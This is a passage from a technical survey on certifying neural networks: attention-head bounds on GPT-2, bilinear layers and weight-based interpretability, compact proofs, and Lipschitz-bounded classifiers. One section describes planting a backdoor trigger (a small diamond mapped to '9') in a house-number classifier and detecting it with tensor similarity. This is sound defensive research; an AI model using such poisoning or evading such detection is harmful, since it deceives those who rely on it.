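Ataei proves that this certificate's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The head's output changes roughly in proportion to the radius, so the error becomes negligible relative to that change as the radius shrinks. With separate ranges for scores and values, the error can shrink only in proportion to the radius and remains a fixed fraction of the change.

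The tests on GPT-2 small covered all 144 heads on five short texts. Every token that a head reads could vary within a ball whose radius was a given percentage of the length of the token's vector. The next table gives the median error as a percentage of the output's range, for heads reading five tokens with a varying query:

| Radius | CROWN | Separate ranges | Semidefinite certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
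| 0.1% | 8.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

In all 5,760 comparisons, including those with fixed queries, the semidefinite certificate was tighter than CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. It took a median of 22 seconds per head with a varying query, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds. With 13 tokens instead of five, the semidefinite certificate took more than six minutes.

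Splitting the score ranges tightens the certificate further. On one text at a radius of 1%, solving 24 semidefinite programs per head reduced the median error from 8.7% to 2.0%. By contrast, when Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on whole vision transformers, splitting operations other than ReLU helped very little.

### Whether softmax is the obstacle

The theorems of the two 2026 papers are compatible. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that softmax is easy to handle once the verifier has independent score ranges, and Ataei cites the same fact as evidence that something other than softmax causes the hardness. The papers differ over what makes attention difficult because they address different problems. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi want to remove an avoidable error in existing verifiers, while Ataei asks what rules out an efficient exact algorithm.

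The GPT-2 measurements partly support both accounts. With a fixed query, at most one factor of each query-key product varies, yet CROWN's error was still about 4.5 times the semidefinite certificate's. That excess comes from how CROWN handles softmax and the product with the values. With a varying query, the ratio of the two errors rose from 8 at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest.

The query-key product seems to cause most of this increase in error. Part of the increase could occur because the scores move about 2.4 times as far when the query varies. But doubling the radius to 2% with a fixed query moves the scores almost as far, and CROWN's error was then 25.5%, compared with 217% for a varying query at 1%.

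The measurements also help explain the results on handwritten digits. The bound from separate ranges is worse than CROWN at very small radii but much better at larger ones, because its relative error barely grows with the radius. The exact softmax method also relies on separate ranges, and it gained most where CROWN's bounds were very loose. For models that also have feed-forward layers, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both bounds for each wrong class and keep the better one. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, this raised the share of test images certified at radius 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0% for a model with 70.8% accuracy.

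### Combining two planes with a ReLU

A verifier can improve its bounds on products without solving semidefinite programs. The 2020 method always used the same one of the two upper McCormick planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both. If the planes are $U_1$ and $U_2$, the smaller of the two is also an upper bound, and it equals

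$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

This expression is not linear, but verifiers already know how to relax a ReLU. Replacing it by a lower line with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the plane

$$(1 - \alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\,U_2.$$

The verifier can tune $\alpha$ for each product by gradient steps, just as α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes for ReLU neurons.

In the bilinear toy network, the upper planes were $4 - 4x_2$ and $4 + 4x_2$. Either plane alone gives an upper bound of 8. Weighting them equally ($\alpha = \tfrac12$) cancels the $x_2$ terms and lowers the bound to 4. This is the best combination, but its bound is still four times the true maximum of 1.

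Liu and colleagues tested their tool, BuFFeT, on 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including two versions of TinyBERT. In each task, one word's vector could vary, and the tool searched for the largest radius it could certify. BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method on one-layer models, but its advantage grew with depth. On some tasks, the radius it certified was 3.6 times as large with six-layer models and about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The tuned version did worse than the 2020 method on only one task.

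The tuning took 33 to 97 times as long as the older method. For six-layer models, the average time rose from about 10 seconds to between 11 and 16 minutes. A simpler version, which chooses one of the two planes by a rule, took at most 1.7 times as long as the older method but improved on it less than the tuning did.

These factors do not show how close the certified radii are to the true ones. BuFFeT's tests measured distance by adding up the absolute changes in the coordinates of a word's vector. In the 2020 tests with the same measure, the certified radius for a three-layer Yelp model was 2% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer. Even a radius several times larger may be too small to contain another word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with methods that choose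 more relevant input sets.

### Layer normalization and whole blocks

Layer normalization is a problem for bound propagation because it computes a variance, which sums the squares of many entries. Suppose a token of GPT-2 small, which has 768 entries, changes by a vector of Euclidean length at most $\rho$. The squares of the changes then sum to at most $\rho^2$. A verifier that bounds each square separately allows almost every square to reach $\rho^2$ at once. Ataei calculates that this makes the bound on the curved part of the variance 767 times too large.

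Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by changing the model. In their 2020 tests, Shi and colleagues removed the variance from layer normalization, so that it only shifts each token's mean, which is linear. The models' accuracy stayed about the same and the bounds became tighter. Liu and colleagues made the same change. The vision transformers in the yearly verification competition use batch normalization instead, which is also linear in a trained network because its means and variances are fixed. Those networks also have only two or three layers.

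Ataei left GPT-2 unchanged but, in the tests on single heads, perturbed the tokens after normalization, so the certificates did not have to cover that step. In another test, which did include normalization, Ataei let one token vary at the input of a complete transformer block and bounded the nonlinear part of the block's effect on a head in the next block. This part is what remains after subtracting the best linear approximation at the original input. Ataei's analysis predicted that bounding each operation separately would overestimate it by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

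Most of the predicted bound, 79% to 92%, came from the GELU activations and the products of attention weights with values, so neither softmax nor the query-key product was the main source of error here. The query-key product might contribute more if several tokens varied, because when only one token varies, few of these products have two varying factors.

### Attention without softmax

Replacing softmax with a simpler function such as sparsemax makes some exact verification methods possible. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. Scores of 1, 0.5 and $-1$ give a threshold of 0.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so binary variables can encode it exactly, just as they encode ReLU.

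*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) formulates the verification of a sparsemax transformer as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, whose solution is the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The constraints are quadratic because attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. According to Liu and colleagues, this exact method scales less well than relaxations.

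Sparsemax does not remove the worst-case hardness either. In Ataei's two-token construction, scaled so that the score $s$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the sparsemax weight of the second token is $(1 + s)/2$, which also increases with $s$, so finding the largest output is still NP-hard.

Linear attention removes the normalization altogether in its simplest form and uses the scores themselves as weights:

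$$y = \sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

With the values fixed as in Ataei's construction, the output is the score itself, so the same hardness result applies. If the values vary too, each layer is a polynomial of degree three in its input tokens. Stacking layers multiplies their degrees, giving degree 27 after three layers and 531,441 after twelve. The polynomial verifier VPN certified almost no images even at degree 8.

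## Bilinear layers in language models, and proofs built from the weights

Dropping softmax makes attention polynomial, but a transformer's feed-forward layers contain curved activations too. In many current language models these layers are gated, which means that they compute

$$g(x) = P\bigl((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\bigr),$$

where $W$, $V$ and $P$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. A common version, SwiGLU, uses the activation $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, known as SiLU or Swish. For every hidden neuron, a verifier has to enclose both this curve and the product. Deleting $\sigma$ leaves a bilinear layer, which contains only the product.

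Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers should be easier to interpret, because linear operations on a three-way table of coefficients describe everything they compute. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a method for finding what a layer responds to without running it on data.

### From products to squares

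Choose a direction $u$ in the layer's output, for example the one that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5. The output in that direction is a weighted sum of products:

$$u \cdot g(x) = \sum_a c_a (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a w_a v_a^\top.$$

Here $w_a$ and $v_a$ are rows of $W$ and $V$, and $c_a$ is the weight with which hidden neuron $a$ contributes. Averaging $Q$ with its transpose makes it symmetric and doesn't change the output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length one, so

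$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

For example, suppose two hidden neurons compute $x_1(x_1 + 4x_2)$ and $x_2 \cdot x_2$, and the output adds them. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the arrow stands for the averaging. The eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$, with eigenvectors along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which gives

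$$x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2 = \tfrac32 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The new form is easier to bound. On the box $[-1,1]^2$, interval arithmetic gives a range of $-6$ to 6 when applied to the original products, and the exact range of $-2$ to 6 when applied to the squares. For a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$ around zero, the eigenvalues give the exact range, here $-\rho^2$ to $3\rho^2$, in any number of dimensions. This method does not extend to boxes in general, because finding the exact range over a box is NP-hard.

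The eigenvalues also limit the error of a simplified description. If we drop every eigenvector whose eigenvalue has absolute value at most $\tau$, the output changes by at most $\tau \lVert x \rVert^2$ for any input $x$. Pearce and colleagues mention that the weights an explanation leaves out could be used to prove bounds on a layer's output, but they do not prove any.

### What the eigenvectors show

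Their image classifiers had one bilinear layer and were trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Most of the eigenvalues were close to zero, and the leading eigenvectors formed recognizable pictures. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had found in *Weight-based Decomposition* that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowers accuracy by less than 1%.

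One test used a public challenge whose answer was already known. The challenge had asked researchers to work out the rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was whether an image resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of that 1. Squaring removes the sign, so this eigenvector matches both the 1 and its negative.

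Examining the weights also exposed faults in models trained without added noise. Some eigenvectors had large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used only the weights to construct border patterns that made such a model misclassify images.

For deeper models, the method needs someone to supply meaningful output directions. In language models, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These autoencoders learn from text, so the analysis no longer depends on the weights alone.

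In a six-layer model trained on short stories, one feature raises the probability of positive words. It activates when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features that favor negative words. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and $-0.66$, reproduce its activation with a correlation of 0.66. In models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. These correlations describe typical text and don't bound the error on an unusual input, which a certificate would have to do.

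### What removing the gate costs

Pearce and colleagues also compared gates in six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters. The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. ReGLU is a gated layer with ReLU as its activation.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

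The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but this advantage almost disappeared when all the models trained for the same amount of time.

Researchers can also remove the gate from a finished model. The function $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$ is SiLU when $\beta = 1$ and $z/2$ when $\beta = 0$, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of text, then trained it on 280 million more. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its gate and trained on the same text, so it gave the correct next token about 5% less probability, on a geometric average. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and they had tried only one schedule.

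All these language models kept softmax attention. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax weights with the product of two separate scores:

$$y_i = \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)(q'_i \cdot k'_j)\, v_j.$$

Each score has degree two in the tokens and the value has degree one, so the output is a polynomial of degree five.

In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Replacing SwiGLU made almost no difference. The model with both replacements needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss, and bilinear attention increased the parameter count by about 10%.

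These figures do not measure actual training time. Softmax attention ran much faster because it had specially optimized code, and Riggs assumed that bilinear attention could be made equally fast. Allowing for such uncertainties, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size. The models also normalize their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation.

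The evidence therefore suggests that removing the gate hurts performance only a little in models with up to about a billion parameters, and that removing softmax may hurt it only a little at half a billion. Frontier models are far larger, and Riggs did not measure how the drop in performance changes with size.

### Comparing networks through their weights

If every operation is polynomial, the weights determine a single table of coefficients, or tensor, for the whole network. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use these tensors to compare networks. For single layers $f$ and $g$, their measure is

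$$\mathrm{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs whose entries are independent standard normal variables. An exact formula gives these averages, so no sampling is necessary. For two quadratic forms with symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the average product is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The similarity is 1 exactly when one layer's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every input.

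A score slightly below 1 guarantees much less. In the two-dimensional example, the full form and its leading square, $\tfrac32(x_1+x_2)^2$, have a similarity of 0.94, but at $(1, -1)$ the full form is $-2$ and the leading square is 0. If a negative output triggers an alarm, the simplified layer never raises one, because the leading square can't be negative.

Writing out the whole tensor would take too much memory for deep networks, so the algorithm works through the layers in order, with only a few matrix multiplications per bilinear layer. However, it accounts for equivalent ways of ordering a product only within each layer. For example, two networks might both compute $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ in their first layer. If the second layer of one multiplies $x_1^2$ by $x_2^2$ and the second layer of the other squares $x_1x_2$, both networks output $x_1^2x_2^2$, but the published algorithm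 gives them a similarity of 0. The method is therefore a sound but incomplete test of whether two deep networks agree up to scale.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used it to detect a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. They trained a one-layer classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued the training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images, all labeled "9". The diamond then produced the answer "9" in 96% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. To measure how clearly each method separated the models saved before the attack from those saved after it, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average within them:

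| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Comparing the weight matrices directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Comparing outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity can be used without knowing the trigger, though in this test it needed models from before the attack for comparison. The largest network analyzed was a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters.

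The measure was also tested on inputs that are not normally distributed. Its correlation with actual similarity was above 0.9 for eight of nine distributions. It was 0.61 for the other, in which one of the four inputs was always $-10$, so many weights had no influence on the answer but still counted toward the measure. The task was to find the second-largest of four numbers. Because a single bilinear layer without bias terms gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output, it got no more than about half the answers right whenever the inputs were distributed symmetrically around zero.

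### An exact description is not a bound

Certificates for a single bilinear layer already exist. The degree-2 networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues verified with VPN compute

$$(W_2^\top z + 1) * (W_1^\top z),$$

followed by a linear layer, which makes them bilinear layers with a bias. At a small radius, VPN settled nearly every image for these networks, but it failed at degree 8.

The eigendecomposition becomes unwieldy with depth too. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg showed how to apply it exactly, working from the last layer back to the first. Each eigenvector in one layer becomes an output direction for the layer before, where it has its own full set of eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions, two layers give 90,000 eigenvectors per digit and three give 27 million. The polynomial's degree also grows quickly. A transformer block with bilinear attention and a bilinear layer has degree ten, so twelve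 blocks have degree $10^{12}$.

Bilinear attention also keeps the query-key product, and Ataei proved that this product alone makes certification over boxes NP-hard. If the two scores are the same number $s$, the attention weight is $s^2$. Reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of $s$, so the largest weight is the square of the largest score, and finding the largest weight is as hard as finding the largest score.

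Nobody seems to have published certificates for a deep bilinear language model. The closest work may be *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers ordinary transformers but keeps the query-key product exact. It represents each perturbed value as a polynomial in shared unknowns between $-1$ and 1, so the difference between two attention scores in the first layer becomes a quadratic. Adding the largest possible value of each term gives an upper bound on that difference. If these bounds show that no other token's score can exceed the top-scoring token's, the top-scoring token provably keeps the most attention.

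On a small model's first layer, this certified as many cases as a strong attack had failed to refute, on average about 28 percentage points more than CROWN. They also examined two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. When every coordinate of the input could change by 0.0005, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, and the other in only 1 of them.

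After the first layer, normalization and activations make the values non-polynomial, so the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation. It estimates the approximation's error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample, but sampling does not cover every input, so these results are not certificates in the strict sense. The method can also use a proven limit on the error, but on a four-layer test model that limit was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

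### Proofs from an explanation

Researchers who understand how a network works might be able to prove things about it with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single softmax attention head and no feed-forward layer. They proved lower bounds on accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, not just those near one input.

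The attention head in each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it in value, whichever number comes last in the sequence. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that computes a bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. Almost all the length of a proof comes from running the program, so they measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. The table shows averages over the 151 models:

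| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, and simplify the query-key matrix | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, and simplify the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |

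The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention taking an average. It checks sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on all such sequences that can be formed from a given input's numbers, it must be right on that input. The proof counts any other input as an error, even if the model answers it correctly.

A shorter proof cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it bounds parts of the calculation separately and adds the worst cases. The resulting bound is loose for the same reason that interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on $x + (-x)$, which is that the worst cases of two parts may require different values of the same number. Gross and colleagues tightened the bound by moving the average effect of a shared number into one part before bounding the parts separately. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2% to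 34.9%.

The proof simplifies the query-key matrix using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The matrix's largest component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the proof keeps that component and bounds the rest. The lower operation count in the last row reflects rounding and the small size of the models. The simplifications are meant to save more as models grow. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose matrix was closer to a single component, which suggests that a more faithful explanation gives a better proof.

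The main obstacle was the accumulation of small unexplained errors. The query-key matrix is a product of several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately, the errors were small, but their worst possible combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless. Similarly, a sum of 10,000 terms, each randomly 1 or $-1$, is typically about 100 in size, but a proof that doesn't add up the terms must allow for 10,000.

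Gross and colleagues suspect that, for many networks, there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest that heuristic arguments about typical cases might have to replace worst-case proofs. Their models had only one layer, so the problem could be much worse in a deep network.

Later work extended the approach to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Earlier explanations of these networks had either left the ReLU layer as a black box or listed its behavior on every input, and such a list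 does not shorten a proof.

Writing a new proof by hand for each model and task does not scale to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features. The construction has an extra error when several features affect the same feed-forward neuron, because their joint effect then differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a bilinear layer, this difference is exactly $2\alpha\beta\, f_1^\top Q f_2$ for features $f_1$ and $f_2$ present in amounts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whereas with ReLU it depends on which neurons are active. Bilinear layers could therefore remove one source of error from such proofs, but error from the parts of each layer that the features don't explain would still accumulate with depth.

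## Networks designed to be certified: Lipschitz-bounded and binarized

Training for ReLU stability or for tight interval bounds makes a network easier to verify, but a verifier still has to bound the neurons again for every input. Two families of networks build more of the proof into the architecture. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, no layer can magnify a change in its input, so the class scores alone give a certificate. In a binarized network, every hidden neuron outputs 1 or −1, so verification becomes a logic problem.

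### A radius from one forward pass

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network whose layers all have constant 1 has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is. The designer sets this bound in advance, whereas LipSDP estimates the constant of a finished network.

Let $M$ be the margin between the two highest scores, and suppose the input changes by a vector of Euclidean length $r$. The vector of scores then moves by at most $r$. The most harmful move lowers the top score and raises a rival's by $r/\sqrt2$ each, which shrinks the margin by $\sqrt2\,r$. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

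$$r < \frac{M}{\sqrt2}.$$

For example, scores of 1.9, 1.4 and 0.2 give a margin of 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.354, or about 90/255. The method is sound but incomplete.

The margin indicates little about robustness if the Lipschitz constant is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a margin of only about 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

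A linear layer has Lipschitz constant 1 if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is 1. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. A training penalty on $W^\top W - I$ only brings $W$ close to orthogonal. Other designs compute $W$ from unrestricted parameters $\theta$, such as by taking the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$, which is always orthogonal. Training must also enlarge the margins, since a network with constant 1 can have margins near zero. A common method subtracts $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which trains the network to score the correct class above the others by at least that much.

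### Why sorting works better than ReLU

The largest radius that can be certified at any input is the distance to the decision boundary. This distance has a gradient of length 1 with respect to the input almost everywhere. If a network's score rises more slowly than the distance does, the certified radius is smaller than the true one.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) show in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a plain stack of ReLU layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, cannot represent a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere unless the function is linear. The chain rule computes the gradient by passing a vector backward through the layers. The vector starts with length 1 and no layer can lengthen it, so every layer must preserve its length. A ReLU layer sets the entries for inactive neurons to zero, so it preserves the length only if every neuron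 that affects the output is active, which makes the network linear. The same theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and any other activation that acts on each neuron separately and never decreases as its input grows.

Limiting each weight matrix to norm 1 prevents a network with one hidden ReLU layer from computing the absolute value. An unrestricted network computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, using two weight matrices that each have norm $\sqrt2$. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives only $|x|/2$. No other network with one hidden ReLU layer and the same limits can compute a larger multiple of $|x|$, because the neurons that produce the rising side and those that produce the falling side share the same norm limits.

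MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. GroupSort sorts bigger groups in the same way. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With MaxMin, a network can compute $|x|$ using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, MaxMin turns this into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$, and the last layer takes the difference and divides by $\sqrt2$.

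Anil and colleagues measured the difference on a task where the best possible score is 1 and the solution consists of cones with slope 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.46, MaxMin networks scored 0.72, and networks that sorted a whole layer at once scored 1.00.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. The main step is to run two networks side by side and apply MaxMin to their outputs, which gives the maximum and minimum of the two functions. Enough maxima and minima of simple functions can approximate any such function. The proof covers networks that limit the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the later matrices. They left open whether the result also holds for networks that instead limit each matrix's largest singular value, as Euclidean designs do.

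The weakness lies in the plain stack and not in ReLU itself. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that ReLU networks regain full expressive power with layers of the form

$$x - \tau W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 2/\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest singular value. With $W = -1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, this is $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Each layer is a gradient step on a convex function, and such a step never moves two points further apart if it is short enough.

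### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The largest certified networks of this type are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Their layers multiply their inputs by orthogonal matrices, shift some channels by one pixel and take the absolute value of a fraction of the channels. After a rotation, taking the absolute value of half the channels is equivalent to MaxMin.

The following table compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs, AOL from 2022 and BRONet from 2025, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

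| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
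| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean change of 36/255 can move one value by 36 gray levels or all of them by 0.65. A radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.9 gray levels per value, so LipNeXt's result there can be roughly compared with those of the networks that Kaulen trained for branch and bound. The best of those networks had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two levels, compared with 55.8% for LipNeXt. LipNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy, 92.7% against 83.5%, though it was also trained on generated images. It also certifies a much larger set around each image, and does so in a single pass, whereas α,β-CROWN was allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

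Extra training images helped more than extra parameters. Without extra images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

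On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the price of certification is far higher:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, an earlier design | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
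| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% accuracy. At the small radius, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a percentage point higher than the BRONet trained with generated images, a model less than a twentieth its size. The gain at radius 1 is larger. On a subset of 400 classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers had almost no effect.

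### When the constant is wrong

These certificates depend on a correct Lipschitz constant. To calculate it, some programs estimate the largest singular value of each weight matrix with the power method, which approaches that value from below. If the program stops early, it underestimates the constant and certifies too large a radius. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the singular value from above.

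They also report that work on a formally verified certifier uncovered flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a 2021 method. In one demonstration, a model appeared certified on 98.42% of the digit test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found many counterexamples within that radius.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a check that accounts for rounding in both the network and the certifier. The check lowers certified accuracy only a little, except on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt trains in low precision and approximates its matrix updates, restoring exact orthogonality once per pass through the data. Its Lipschitz constant therefore also depends on the arithmetic used in training.

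### Boxes instead of balls

For a limit on each pixel separately, the designer can measure every layer's inputs and outputs by their largest entry. The top score can then fall by $\epsilon$ while a rival's rises by $\epsilon$, so the certified radius is $M/2$. (Anil and colleagues' printed condition allows a radius four times too large.)

ℓ∞-distance networks build this measure into the neuron. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron computes

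$$\max_j |x_j - w_j| + b,$$

the largest difference between its input and a stored vector $w$. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, neither does this value, so the network needs no limits on its weights. The maximum is already nonlinear, so it needs no separate activation either. Training is harder, because for most inputs the gradient passes through only one entry per neuron.

### Transformers have no such constant

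Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. A head with one-number tokens is enough to see why. Let the tokens be $x$, $R$ and $-R$, and set all the weights to 1. The output for the token $x$ is then

$$y = \frac{x e^{x^2} + R e^{xR} - R e^{-xR}}{e^{x^2} + e^{xR} + e^{-xR}}.$$

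At $x = 0$ its slope is $(1 + 2R^2)/3$, which is 67 for $R = 10$ and about 6,667 for $R = 100$. The slope grows with $R^2$ because a small change in the query moves the scores in proportion to $R$, which shifts attention between values that are $2R$ apart. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so softmax alone does not cause the steep slope.

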